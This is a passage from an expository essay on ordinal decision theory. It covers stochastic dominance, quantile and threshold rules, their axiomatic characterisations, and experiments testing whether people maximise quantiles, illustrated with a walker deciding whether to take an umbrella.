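So C(2n, n + 1) patterns, a fraction n/(n + 1) of the total, break the condition. X dominates Y in the remaining 1/(n + 1). By symmetry Y dominates X equally often, and the two can't happen together, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2/(n + 1).

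With n = 3 there are 20 patterns. X dominates in five of them (YYYXXX, YYXYXX, YYXXYX, YXYYXX and YXYXYX) and Y dominates in another five, so dominance settles half of them. With n = 10 it settles 2/11, about 18%.

We can also fix the outcomes and draw the probabilities at random, as *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* does. If there are n + 1 outcomes and every list of probabilities is equally likely, the n cumulative probabilities below 1 are distributed like n sorted random numbers. The same count applies, so the chance that two random lotteries are comparable is again 2/(n + 1). For the walker's three outcomes, it is two thirds.

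Real options are not independent draws, and treating them as if they were could make dominance seem either rarer or more common than it is. A cheaper supplier of the same goods dominates a more expensive one however many outcomes there are. But people rarely deliberate over options that are obviously worse, so the choices they find hard tend to involve trade-offs, such as between safety and a chance of something better.

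### Adding background noise

Tarsney proposes to treat dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, under which an option is permissible unless some alternative strictly dominates it. This seems too permissive. If only the number of lives saved matters, the theory allows someone to choose a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. But Tarsney argues that the theory becomes much more demanding once we include the chooser's uncertainty about everything else.

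Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) independently discovered the same effect in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. They prove that if X has a higher mean than Y, then X + Z strictly dominates Y + Z for some random quantity Z that is independent of both. A Z with a finite mean can do this only if X has the higher mean. In one of their examples, a gamble pays $12 or loses $10 with equal chances. It doesn't dominate doing nothing, because of the possible loss, but it does once we add the right background risk to both options, such as uncertainty about the value of a house. A risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough.

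To see why, take any target s for the person's total wealth. The gamble helps them reach s if they win and their background wealth is up to $12 below s. It makes them miss s if they lose and their background wealth is less than $10 above s. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching s whenever

Pr(s − 12 ≤ Z < s) > Pr(s ≤ Z < s + 10)

If Z is spread so widely that its density is almost flat over this $22 range, the wider interval has the higher probability. The gamble dominates if the inequality holds for every s.

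The inequality is hardest to satisfy in the far left tail, where the density rises towards the centre and is therefore higher in the interval above s. For a normal distribution, the proportional rise gets steeper without limit further out, so the inequality eventually fails. Noise with a lowest possible value fails as well, since losing the gamble could take the total below anything possible without the gamble. Pomatto and colleagues therefore use noise that is 99% normal, with a small added component that thickens the tails.

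Tarsney calculates how close dominance then comes to maximising the mean. Suppose an action has a 0.5 chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving two lives, and the background is a bell-like distribution with exponential tails and 95% of its probability within 500 lives of the centre. The action has a higher mean than doing nothing if p exceeds 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p exceeds about 0.25226. If the possible benefit is 2,000 lives instead of two, the action has the higher mean if p exceeds 0.00025, but it dominates only if p exceeds about 0.0030, more than ten times as much. Tarsney welcomes this gap because he wants a theory that requires people to take ordinary good bets but doesn't require them to pursue tiny chances of enormous benefits.

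Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value with dominance altogether, but would use it as a backup where expected values fail.

### Why addition brings back a cardinal scale

Adding noise to an outcome makes sense only if outcomes can be added. There is a natural way to add dollars or lives, but a ranking alone does not define addition. If we replace the $10 loss with a $20 loss, losing, doing nothing and winning keep their order, but the gamble's mean falls to −$4, so no background risk with a finite mean can make the gamble dominate doing nothing.

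The umbrella choice depends on the scale in the same way. With an even chance of rain, taking the umbrella has the higher mean on Ana's scale, so adding suitable noise makes taking it dominant. On Ben's scale, leaving it has the higher mean, so suitable noise makes leaving it dominant instead. The friend who knows only the ranking therefore has to choose a scale before adding noise.

Tarsney acknowledges that his main argument needs a cardinal representation, although dominance itself does not. He points out that we could derive such a representation from a richer ranking of combinations of the option's own result with a background result. Suppose the walker's lunch may be hot or cold, and a hot lunch exactly makes up for getting wet instead of staying dry with the umbrella. If it also exactly makes up for carrying the umbrella instead of having free hands, the two differences in value must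 be equal on any scale that adds the value of the lunch to the value of the walk. We can then infer ratios of differences from the walker's ranking without using lotteries. But this requires more information than the order of three outcomes, and it assumes that the value of staying dry doesn't depend on the lunch.

Pomatto and colleagues consider rules that give every lottery over amounts a single value. They prove that the mean is the only such rule that values a sure 1 at 1, never gives a dominant lottery the lower value, and values the sum of two independent lotteries at the sum of their values. The median meets the first two conditions but not the third. For example, a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise has a median of 0, but the sum of two independent copies has a median of 1, because it pays at least 1 with probability 0.64.

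## Which rules rank every gamble and still respect the ordering?

From worst to best, the walker's three outcomes have chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the morning and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 in the evening. Stochastic dominance can't rank these two options. Manski's two rules can rank them without cardinal utilities, but the walker has to supply something besides the ranking of outcomes.

Under the *quantile rule*, the walker chooses a fraction α and ranks lotteries by their quantile at α. A walker who maximises the lower quartile (α = 1/4) goes in the morning, because the morning quantile is staying dry with the umbrella and the evening quantile is getting wet. A walker who maximises the median (α = 1/2) goes in the evening, because the morning quantile is the same but the evening quantile is now having free hands.

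Under the *threshold rule*, the walker chooses an outcome τ and ranks lotteries by the probability of an outcome better than τ. If τ is getting wet, the morning ranks higher, with a probability of 0.8 against 0.6 for the evening. If τ is staying dry with the umbrella, the evening ranks higher, with 0.6 against 0.5. Manski traced this rule back at least to the mathematician Harald Cramér in 1930, but knew of no earlier proposal of the quantile rule.

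Both rules are ordinally invariant on a common scale, for the same reason. If m is an order-preserving transformation, a lottery's new utility is at most m(t) exactly when its old utility is at most t. So if F is the cumulative distribution on the old scale and H the one on the new scale,

H(m(t)) = F(t)

H therefore reaches the height α at the same outcome as F does, and only the label of that outcome changes:

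Q_α(H) = m(Q_α(F))

Applying an increasing function m to the outcomes keeps the lotteries' quantiles in the same order. The threshold rule scores a lottery by its probability of exceeding a threshold τ, which is 1 − F(τ), where F is the lottery's cumulative distribution function. After the transformation, the threshold becomes m(τ) and the distribution function becomes H, so the new score is 1 − H(m(τ)), which equals the old one.

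This last step requires moving the threshold to m(τ). If the threshold stayed at 0.5, exceeding it would mean staying dry on Ana's scale, which favours the morning, but having free hands on Ben's, which favours the evening.

The economist Kenneth Arrow remarked in 1951 that the threshold rule is a special case of expected utility. If every outcome better than τ has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0, a gamble's expected utility is its probability of beating τ. This is consistent with the result that only positive affine transformations preserve expected utility's ranking of gambles, because when a utility function has only two values, every order-preserving transformation has the same effect as a positive affine one. Replacing 0 and 1 with 5 and 9, for example, is the same as multiplying by 4 and adding 5. But the two-valued function doesn't represent the walker's full ranking.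 If τ is getting wet, it gives the two dry outcomes the same utility, although the walker prefers the one with free hands. Manski suspects that researchers neglected the threshold rule because this utility function looked uninteresting.

### Maximin, maximax and a mixture of the two

The extreme cases of the quantile rule, *maximin* and *maximax*, are much older than the rule. Maximin ranks lotteries by their worst possible outcome and maximax by their best. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, Rostek (2010) treats them as maximising the 0-quantile and the 1-quantile, where the 0-quantile is the worst outcome with a positive probability. She repeats the common complaint that both rules base choices on outcomes that may be very unlikely. For example, someone who followed maximin would never drive a car. The quantiles in between give less extreme rules that are still ordinal.

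A weighted average of the worst and best outcomes, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, isn't ordinal, though it also looks like a moderate compromise. With equal weights, it scores each option as expected utility does when the chance of rain is one half, so the choice between taking the umbrella and leaving it again reverses between Ana's scale and Ben's. The quantile rule avoids this because it values a lottery by a single outcome rather than an average.

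### Why quantiles are almost the only possibility

Suppose a chooser ranks all lotteries and cares only about outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose also that outcomes can be any real number, higher is better, and every lottery X has a certainty equivalent c(X). If the ranking is ordinally invariant and never puts a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, the chooser must rank lotteries by a quantile.

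1. *The certainty equivalent moves with the scale.* X is as good as getting c(X) for sure. By invariance, m(X) is as good as getting m(c(X)) for sure, so c(m(X)) = m(c(X)).
2. *It is one of the lottery's own outcomes.* Suppose an even gamble between 0 and 1 had a certainty equivalent of 0.5. Cubing leaves 0 and 1 where they are, so the gamble doesn't change and its certainty equivalent should still be 0.5. But step 1 requires it to move to 0.125. The same contradiction arises for any lottery with finitely many outcomes, because some order-preserving transformation fixes all of them and moves any other number we choose.
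3. *Gambles with two outcomes have a cut-off.* Consider a gamble that gives the worse outcome with probability p and the better one otherwise. By step 2, it is worth either the worse outcome or the better one. Some order-preserving transformation turns any such pair of outcomes into any other, so the answer depends only on p. Raising p can't make the gamble better. There is therefore a cut-off α, below which the gamble is worth its better outcome and above which it is worth its worse one.
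4. *The cut-off determines the value of every other lottery.* Take the morning walk and a cut-off of 0.25. If we make it worse by replacing free hands with the umbrella, we get a 0.2 chance of getting wet and otherwise the umbrella. Since 0.2 is below the cut-off, this is worth the umbrella. If we instead make the morning better by replacing getting wet with the umbrella, we get an even gamble between the umbrella and free hands. Since 0.5 is above the cut-off, this is also worth the umbrella. The morning lies between the two and must be worth the umbrella as well, which is its lower quartile.

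Step 4 works for any lottery with finitely many outcomes. We first lower every outcome above the quantile to the quantile and every outcome below it to the worst outcome, and then raise outcomes in the corresponding way.

Someone with cut-off α takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above α and leaves it at home when the chance is below α, wherever the middle outcome lies between the other two. The walker's friend therefore needs only one number, α, for all intermediate outcomes, whereas expected utility required a separate indifference probability for each. The ranking of outcomes doesn't determine α, so the friend still has to ask for it.

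### The exact theorems

The argument leaves open what happens when p equals α exactly, and it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, deals with both points by adding a continuity condition. The theorem concerns an index ρ, which attaches a number to every distribution, and it has three conditions:

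- *Ordinal covariance.* For every strictly increasing, continuous function m that maps the number line onto itself, ρ(m(X)) = m(ρ(X)).
- *Monotonicity.* If X dominates Y, then ρ(X) is at least ρ(Y).
- *Semicontinuity.* The lower version says that if none of a sequence of distributions has a value above x, and the sequence converges to some distribution, then its limit doesn't have a value above x either. The upper version says the same with "below" in place of "above".

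*One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2021) restates the theorem with lower semicontinuity. An index on distributions with bounded outcomes meets the three conditions if and only if it is the quantile, as defined earlier, at some fraction above 0 and at most 1. A gamble with p = α is then valued at its worse outcome. Lower semicontinuity also rules out maximin, which values a gamble with any chance of disaster, however small, at the disaster itself, so the value jumps up when the chance reaches zero. Chambers's published abstract uses upper semicontinuity, which values a gamble with p = α at its better outcome and rules out maximax instead of maximin.

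In the published version of 2023, Fadina and colleagues need only one condition: the index must commute with every increasing, continuous function, including functions with flat stretches, which can merge different outcomes. An index that uses the median for lotteries with two outcomes and the lower quartile for all others satisfies Chambers's ordinal covariance, because a strictly increasing function never changes the number of outcomes. But it isn't monotone. A lottery with a 0.4 chance of 0 and a 0.6 chance of 1 has a value of 1. If half of that 0.6 chance goes to an outcome of 2 instead, the lottery improves but its value drops to 0. A function that lowers every outcome above 1 to 1 turns the improved lottery back into the original, which would then need a value of 0 rather than 1, so the condition rules this index out.

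The single condition therefore makes a separate monotonicity assumption unnecessary, but it is stronger than ordinal invariance because it also covers functions that don't preserve the walker's ranking, such as one that gives the same value to staying dry with the umbrella and staying dry without it. For someone who wants only to respect the ranking, it seems easier to accept Chambers's version and defend monotonicity separately.

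Even conditions that allow a cardinal scale can lead to quantiles. In *Multiple Adjusted Quantiles*, Chambers and Miller (2023) require covariance only under positive affine transformations, which the mean also satisfies. Their other main condition combines two lotteries by taking the better of their quantiles at every fraction, and requires the combination to be worth exactly as much as the better of the two. Combining the morning and the evening this way gives a 0.2 chance of getting wet, 0.2 of the umbrella and 0.6 of free hands. Its expected utility for Ana is 0.72, above both the morning (0.68) and the evening (0.6), so the mean fails the condition. Its median is free hands, the same as the evening's, so the median meets the condition in this case. With lower semicontinuity added, only quantiles satisfy all the conditions.

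### Indices and rankings

Ordinal covariance concerns the number an index assigns to a lottery, while ordinal invariance concerns only how the index ranks lotteries. The cube of the median ranks lotteries exactly as the median does, so it is invariant. But if we double all utilities, the cube of the median goes up eightfold instead of doubling, so it isn't covariant. An index that gives every lottery the same number is also invariant without being covariant.

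Fadina and colleagues use certainty equivalents to connect the two properties, as in step 1 above. They consider complete and transitive rankings that depend only on probabilities and give every lottery a certainty equivalent. They prove that such a ranking is invariant under all increasing, continuous functions if and only if it maximises a quantile, minimises a quantile or treats all lotteries as equally good. If we also assume that better outcomes are preferable, only quantile maximisation remains.

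The theorem doesn't cover the threshold rule, for two reasons. First, a lottery with a 0.8 chance of success is better than any sure failure and worse than any sure success, so it has no certainty equivalent. Second, the rule refers to a particular outcome, the threshold τ, and the theorem's transformations apply to the lotteries but not to τ. With τ fixed, the rule is invariant only under transformations that map τ to itself.

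Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, suggest measuring how ordinal an index is by the set of transformations it commutes with. The mean commutes only with the positive affine transformations, while a quantile commutes with every strictly increasing, continuous function from the number line onto itself. Many other indices lie in between. For example, we could value a lottery at the middle of three numbers: its lower quartile, its median and some fixed level z. If the quartile is below z and the median is above it, the lottery is worth z, even if z isn't one of its outcomes. Bellini and Liebrich prove that such an index commutes with exactly the transformations that leave z unchanged. Someone with one meaningful reference point, such as breaking even, could therefore use it without attaching meaning to the distances between outcomes.

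### Choosing without given probabilities

All of these theorems take the probabilities as given. Rostek instead starts, as Savage did, from preferences between acts, and derives the probabilities. Under her main axiom, every act has a *pivotal event*. Outcomes outside that event can change without affecting the act's value, as long as none crosses the pivotal outcome. For a walker who maximises the lower quartile, the pivotal event in the morning is taking the umbrella and staying dry, so the morning is worth no less to this walker if getting wet becomes more dangerous.

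Her other axioms require that preferences form a complete, transitive order, that the chooser isn't indifferent between all acts, that comparisons of likelihood never reverse each other, and that events can be divided finely enough. If real numbers can represent all the distinct levels of outcome, preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the chooser maximises a quantile at some unique fraction. The utility function is unique only up to order-preserving transformations. The probabilities are unique unless the chooser follows maximin or maximax, which depend only on which events are possible.

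Savage's method of finding a person's probabilities by asking which of two events they prefer to bet on doesn't work here. Someone who maximises the median is indifferent between a bet that wins with probability 0.3 and one that wins with probability 0.2, since the median outcome of both is losing. We can still tell the events apart if we let both bets also win on a third event, which has probability 0.25 and doesn't overlap with the other two. The chances of winning are then 0.55 and 0.45, so only the first bet has winning as its median outcome.

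*Quantiles and Medians* (2005) proves that if no probabilities are given, every monotone and ordinally covariant index is a quantile with respect to a *capacity*, a measure of likelihood under which the values of two mutually exclusive events need not add up to the value of their union. The result holds even if we require covariance only under increasing, concave transformations, the ones that make an expected utility maximiser more risk-averse.

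### Breaking ties

The morning walk strictly dominates the afternoon walk, yet someone who maximises the median is indifferent between them, because the median outcome of both is staying dry with the umbrella. Similarly, under the threshold rule, a walker who cares only about the chance of staying dry would see no improvement if every dry walk with an umbrella became a dry walk with free hands. Both rules respect dominance in the weak sense that they never favour a dominated option, but they can rank it equal to the option that dominates it.

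Manski's remedy is to compare a sequence of quantiles. The walker compares medians first and, if these are equal, compares lower quartiles, which favour the morning because its lower quartile is carrying an umbrella and the alternative's is getting wet. A sequence of thresholds works the same way. If a sequence of quantiles includes enough fractions to distinguish any two distributions, the rule always chooses a strictly dominant option. None of that option's quantiles is lower than the other option's, so the first quantile that differs must favour it. The rule remains ordinally invariant because each comparison in it is.

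This doesn't contradict the theorem about rankings, because the refined rule lacks certainty equivalents. Suppose a lottery has the same median as some sure outcome but a better quantile later in the sequence, and no worse quantile before that. The lottery is then better than that outcome but worse than any sure outcome even slightly above it, so no sure outcome is exactly as good as the lottery. The walker also has to choose the sequence, since a different order of quantiles can break ties differently. Manski would instead accept leaving tied options unranked.

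### Caution as a choice of quantile

The walker's choice of α also expresses an attitude to risk, as a comparison of the morning and the evening shows.

| Fraction α | Morning quantile | Evening quantile | Better walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | wet | wet | tie |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | dry with umbrella | wet | morning |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | dry with umbrella | dry with free hands | evening |
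| Above 0.5 | dry with free hands | dry with free hands | tie |

Manski calls a lottery G riskier than a lottery F if their cumulative distributions cross once (though they may also touch), with F lower before the crossing and higher after it. The evening is riskier than the morning in this sense, because both getting wet and having free hands are more likely. Order-preserving transformations move the crossing along the scale but don't remove it. Manski proves that people who maximise a higher quantile are more willing to take the riskier option, as are people with a higher threshold under the threshold rule.

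We can compare the fractions of two people who want entirely different things, whereas the expected utility theorem about Ana and Ben applied only because they ranked the outcomes identically. One expected utility maximiser can also be more cautious than another about some gambles and less cautious about others, but the person with the lower fraction is never the bolder of the two. Rostek therefore uses the fraction as a measure of tolerance for downside risk.

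"Riskier" has an unusual meaning here. The two lotteries need not have the same average, or any average at all. Manski notes that of two different sure outcomes, each counts as riskier than the other, and the same is true whenever one lottery dominates another. The definition is therefore informative only when neither lottery dominates the other.

He also interprets the choice of α in terms of forecasting. The lower quartile is the best forecast of a lottery's utility for someone who considers it three times as bad to forecast one unit too high as one unit too low. The median is best for someone who considers the two errors equally bad. The same outcome gives the best forecast whatever utility scale is used, even though the size of the errors depends on the scale.

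### Han's optimist and pessimist

Han rejected the idea of a vote over the quantiles because the resulting preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose each of three lotteries has three equally likely outcomes:

- A gives 3, 4 or 8.
- B gives 2, 6 or 7.
- C gives 1, 5 or 9.

A beats B on the lowest and highest outcomes, B beats C on the lowest and middle ones, and C beats A on the middle and highest ones. Each wins its comparison with two thirds of the vote.

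Ranking by medians avoids the circle, but Han saw no reason to prefer the median to another quantile, such as the one at 0.618. Han therefore settled on two rules that use a threshold outcome. The optimist chooses the gamble most likely to turn out better than the threshold, and the pessimist chooses the one least likely to turn out worse. If the threshold is staying dry with the umbrella, the optimist goes in the evening, when the chance of doing better is 0.6 rather than 0.5, and the pessimist goes in the morning, when the risk of doing worse is 0.2 rather than 0.4.

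The optimist and the pessimist disagree here only because the morning walk may end exactly at the threshold. If neither option can end there, each option's chance of doing better and risk of doing worse add up to 1, so an optimist and a pessimist with the same threshold always agree. To distinguish them in general, we would have to give them different thresholds, as Manski does.

Han doesn't say how to choose the threshold, and the choice seems no less arbitrary than that of a quantile. It is also unclear whether the threshold must stay the same across comparisons. If it may vary, preferences can again form a cycle. For example, an optimist who uses 7.5 to compare A with B, 5.5 to compare B with C and 8.5 to compare C with A prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

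## What is lost by choosing according to a quantile, and do people do it?

A quantile rule values a lottery at one of its outcomes and ignores how good or bad the others are. Suppose the walker can take a cliff path, with a 0.49 chance of a fatal fall and a 0.51 chance of staying dry with free hands, or a road that is sure to keep them dry with the umbrella. The median outcome on the cliff path is staying dry with free hands, so a walker who maximises the median takes the path. This walker would make the same choice if the fall caused only a bruise. But if the chance of a fatal fall rises from 0.49 to 0.5, the median outcome becomes death and the walker takes the road.

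An expected utility maximiser could also take the cliff path, but only with unusual preferences. If death has utility 0 and staying dry with free hands has utility 1, the path has an expected utility of 0.51, so they would take it only if staying dry with the umbrella had a utility below 0.51. For most people that utility is very close to 1, because they would accept only a tiny risk of death to have their hands free.

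Choosing a lower quantile reduces the risk that is ignored, but it can also lead people to reject very good gambles because of a small, unlikely loss. Someone who maximises the 0.01 quantile still ignores a 0.009 chance of death. They also turn down a gamble that loses one cent with probability 0.011 and otherwise wins a million dollars.

Insensitivity to extreme outcomes can also be useful. Rostek notes that a few extreme results can dominate a mean, and that some distributions have no mean at all. Quantiles avoid both problems. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* that oil and gas executives look at the levels of production that a well has a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of exceeding. But Rostek advises against quantile maximisation when the spread of outcomes matters, as it often does for investors.

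### All or nothing

Suppose an investor puts a share w of their money into a safe asset that pays r and the rest into a risky asset that pays R. For w below 1, the total rises with R, so its quantile is

Q_α(w·r + (1 − w)·R) = w·r + (1 − w)·Q_α(R)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of r and Q_α(R), so the investor does best by putting everything into the asset with the larger of these two values. de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020), in *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models*, contrast this with standard mean-variance theory, in which investors usually hold some of each asset. If the risky asset is equally likely to pay any amount between $0 and $20, its lower quartile is $5. An investor who maximises the lower quartile buys only the risky asset when the safe one pays $4.99, but switches entirely to the safe one when it pays $5.01.

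Cautious quantile maximisers may still divide their money between two risky assets. Suppose two independent assets are each equally likely to pay any amount between $0 and $1. The quantile at 0.08 is 8 cents for either asset alone but 20 cents for an equal split, because the two assets seldom do badly together. Investors who maximise a quantile above the median put everything into one asset.

### A plan that the agent abandons

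Quantile maximisers can also change their minds without learning anything unexpected. Suppose an agent who maximises the median gets 0 with probability 0.4, and otherwise chooses between 1 for sure and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. At the start, the agent plans to take the 1. That plan gives 1 with probability 0.6, so its median is 1, while the plan to gamble gives 10 with probability only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so its median is 0. But if the choice arrives, the agent prefers the gamble, because its median is then 10.

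| | Take 1 for sure | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Median when the choice arrives | 1 | 10 |
| Median from the start | 1 | 0 |
| Mean when the choice arrives | 1 | 6 |
| Mean from the start | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The agent therefore plans to take 1 but then takes the gamble. An agent who maximises the mean has no such conflict, because the 0.4 chance of getting 0 reduces both means by the same proportion.

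The example violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The gamble is better than a sure 1, so a 0.6 chance of the gamble, with 0 otherwise, should be better than a 0.6 chance of the sure 1, with 0 otherwise. The median ranks them the other way round. The median satisfies the order axiom, since medians are numbers and can always be compared. Continuity fails only in borderline cases. An even gamble between 0 and 10 has a median of 0, so it is worse than a sure 1. But if we mix it with any chance of a sure 10, the chance of getting 0 drops below one half and the median rises to 10. No mixture of the two is worse than a sure 1, although the axiom requires one.

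Someone could make money from this agent. At the start, they offer to remove the option of gambling for a fee of 0.5, which the agent pays only if the choice arrives. The agent accepts because this raises the median from 0 to 0.5. If the choice arrives, they offer to sell the option back for another 0.5. The agent accepts again because the gamble has a median of 9 after both fees. It ends up with the original gamble minus 1. An agent who foresaw the second offer would gain nothing by accepting the first, since the median from the start would be 0 either way.

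The usual argument for independence is that the agent should ignore the initial 0.4 chance of getting 0 because their choice can't affect it. A median maximiser can reply that they care about the total chance of getting nothing. When the choice arrives, the gamble has a 0.4 chance of paying nothing, which is below their limit of one half. But viewed from the start, a plan to gamble has a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 chance of paying nothing, which is above the limit. To act on this view, the agent has to stick to a plan of taking 1 even though the gamble looks better when the choice arrives.

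The agent could instead work backwards, replacing each later lottery with its median. In this example, they would plan to gamble from the start and would not change their mind later, but the plan's overall median would be 0 when they could have had 1. Quantile models can be consistent over time, and *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) credits de Castro and Galvao with a general model of this kind.

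A defender may also point out that many people violate independence, as in Allais's example, though no single quantile explains their choices there. Someone who prefers a sure $100 to the lottery with a 1% chance of nothing must be maximising a quantile at 0.01 or below, while someone who prefers a 10% chance of $500 to an 11% chance of $100 must be maximising one above 0.9. Manski's method of breaking ties can produce both preferences, for example if the person compares quantiles at 0.01 first and then at 0.95.

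### Students choosing between lotteries

De Castro, Galvao, Noussair and Qiao tested whether people maximise quantiles in an experiment with 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona in early 2020. Each student made 242 choices between two lotteries, in two rounds of 121. Option A paid $6 or $10. Option B paid $2 or $16 in one round and $2 or $24 in the other. Within each round, the chance of the lower payment varied independently for each option, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

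Raising the top prize from $16 to $24 doesn't change the order of the four payments, so someone who maximises a fixed quantile should choose the same way in both rounds. The students chose option B more often when it could pay $24, so as a group they responded to the size of the prize.

The researchers then fitted two models to each student's choices. In the expected utility model, the utility of x dollars is x^γ, and in the other model the student maximises the quantile at τ. Each model has one number to estimate (γ or τ) and allows for some randomness, with the student more likely to choose option B as its advantage grows. The estimates of τ averaged 0.42, and about 80% of them were between 0.3 and 0.6.

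The students responded to the larger prize less than the expected utility model predicts for a fixed γ. The average estimate of γ fell from 1.04 to 0.86 among men and from 0.96 to 0.77 among women, while the average τ barely changed. De Castro and colleagues explain that a student who ignored the larger prize would produce exactly this pattern. But they presume that few people would keep the same quantile if the top prize were a million dollars.

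The researchers classified the students by counting how many choices each model predicted correctly. A model predicts option B if it gives B a probability above a cut-off, and the researchers tried three cut-offs.

In eight further rounds, the students chose one of six rules for a computer to follow on their behalf. Three rules maximised average earnings, the average square root of earnings or the average square of earnings. The other three maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% (the median) or 75% chance of earning. The most popular rules were average earnings and the median.

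| Basis of classification | Quantile | Expected utility | Tied or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted choices, cut-off 0.4 | 21 | 38 | 2 |
| Fitted choices, cut-off 0.5 | 19 | 40 | 2 |
| Fitted choices, cut-off 0.6 | 25 | 35 | 1 |
| Same type of rule in at least 5 of 8 rounds | 19 | 29 | 13 |
| Same type of rule in at least 6 of 8 rounds | 13 | 17 | 31 |
| Same type of rule in at least 7 of 8 rounds | 10 | 12 | 39 |

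Expected utility fits slightly more students than the quantile model does. At the 0.5 cut-off, the models' average rates of correct prediction differ by less than one percentage point. The published version, *Do people maximize quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022), reports that the quantile model does better for 32%–55% of participants, depending on the measure.

Half of the rules on the menu were quantile rules, so students could often have chosen them by chance. If all 61 students had picked at random, we would expect about 22 to choose quantile rules in at least five rounds, which is more than the 19 who did. But we would expect only about two to choose them in at least seven rounds, and ten did. The seven-round criterion therefore gives the best evidence that some students deliberately favoured quantile rules.

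The fits show only which of two simple models better predicts a student's choices. The researchers acknowledge that a more flexible utility function, or a model in which people distort probabilities, might fit better, though either would have more parameters to adjust. The students earned only $16.60 on average, so the results are weak evidence about choices with large stakes.

### Dividing money between two assets

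The all-or-nothing prediction gives a more demanding test. In *Experiments on portfolio selection* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2022), 71 students each divided 100 tokens between two assets in 90 tasks. Risky assets were equally likely to pay any amount within a stated range, and some tasks included a safe asset. The researchers compared the quantile model with a mean-variance model, in which people maximise the average payment minus a penalty for its variance.

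The average estimated quantile was 0.32, which indicates more caution than in the lottery experiment. Someone with that quantile values a risky asset paying between $0 and $20 at $6.40. They should therefore buy only the risky asset when the safe one pays $6 and only the safe asset when it pays $8. The students' choices fitted the quantile model well when the safe payment was $2, since most put no more than a quarter of their tokens into the safe asset. But as the safe payment rose, they gradually moved tokens into the safe asset, as the mean-variance model predicts.

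When the researchers combined each student's results across tasks, the mean-variance model did better for most students. When they looked at each task separately, the quantile model generally had more support, especially where one asset was obviously better than the other. The researchers suggest that people spread their money between assets they find hard to compare. Neither result is a direct test of expected utility, because the mean-variance model matches expected utility only under special assumptions, such as normally distributed payments with a particular utility function.

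### Judging health policy by a quantile

A planner who chooses for a whole population can also use a quantile rule. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, replace the possible states of the world with the members of the population. Each policy then produces a distribution of welfare across people, and the planner chooses the policy with the highest welfare at a given quantile. Using a lower quantile expresses a greater aversion to inequality, and the limiting case is the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to maximise the welfare of the worst-off person.

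Health economists usually compare treatments by their average effect on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in a worse state counts for less. The scale is cardinal, so an improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 has to be worth as much as one from 0.6 to 0.8. To place health states on it, researchers ask people to choose between ten years in some state and a shorter time in full health. If someone prefers ten years with severe pain to five healthy years, but prefers six healthy years to the ten with pain, then those ten years are worth between five and six healthy years to them.

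Some people consider certain health states worse than death, and the standard survey doesn't let them express very negative values. Analysts often estimate the missing values by assuming that valuations follow a normal distribution, and the resulting average can be badly wrong if that assumption is false. Manski and Mullahy also doubt that people have well-defined utilities for very poor health, and that society would want a few extreme answers to strongly influence policy. A quantile avoids much of this difficulty. If a tenth of respondents rate a state at or below the lowest value that the survey allows, the lower quartile and the median don't depend on how far below that value their true valuations lie.

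The planner still has to compare welfare between people, just as a quantile maximiser has to compare outcomes between states. Manski and Mullahy use years in full health as the common scale, so five healthy years count the same for everyone. The planner only needs to rank other lives against these, without deciding how much more ten healthy years are worth than five.

The calculations would have to change as well. Analysts now average people's valuations of each health state and then average again over the states that patients experience. This works because a suitably weighted average of averages equals the overall average. Quantiles do not combine this way, as in the two-stage gamble, so the planner would need to know how QALYs vary across people, not just the published average for each health state.

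Manski and Mullahy accept that the planner must also decide which quantile matters. They simulated a million people over ten years, including a group in full health with a 5% chance of dying each year. The group averaged 7.62 QALYs, with a lower quartile of 5 and a median of 10. A treatment that prevented every death would raise the average and the lower quartile to 10 but leave the median unchanged. A planner who maximised the median would give no weight to saving the 40% of the group who would die within the ten years without treatment.

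## What if outcomes can be compared only within each state of the world?

A cook who ranks acts by a quantile has to compare outcomes that can happen only if the egg is fresh with outcomes that can happen only if it is rotten. A rule with state-by-state ordinal invariance does not use such comparisons.

To state the axiom formally, let [f ≥ g] be the event that act f does at least as well as act g, meaning the set of states in which f's outcome is at least as good as g's. Let f ≿ g mean that the chooser ranks f at least as high as g. Fargier and Perny require the following for any acts f, g, f′ and g′:

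If [f ≥ g] = [f′ ≥ g′] and [g ≥ f] = [g′ ≥ f′], then f ≿ g exactly when f′ ≿ g′

### The one rule that remains

For any two acts f and g, let A be the event [f ≥ g] and B the event [g ≥ f]. Let x and y be two outcomes, with x better than y. Let f′ give x in every state in A and y in all others, and let g′ give x in every state in B and y in all others.

- If f and g tie in a state, the state belongs to both A and B, so f′ and g′ both give x.
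- If f does better in a state, the state belongs only to A, so f′ gives x and g′ gives y.
- If g does better, the state belongs only to B, so f′ gives y and g′ gives x.

The new acts therefore compare with each other in every state just as f and g do, and the chooser must rank them in the same way. But f′ and g′ are simply bets on A and B with the same prizes. Like Savage, we can take a preference for betting on A to show that the chooser thinks A is likelier. By the axiom, this can't depend on which prizes we chose. So

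f ≿ g exactly when [f ≥ g] is at least as likely as [g ≥ f]

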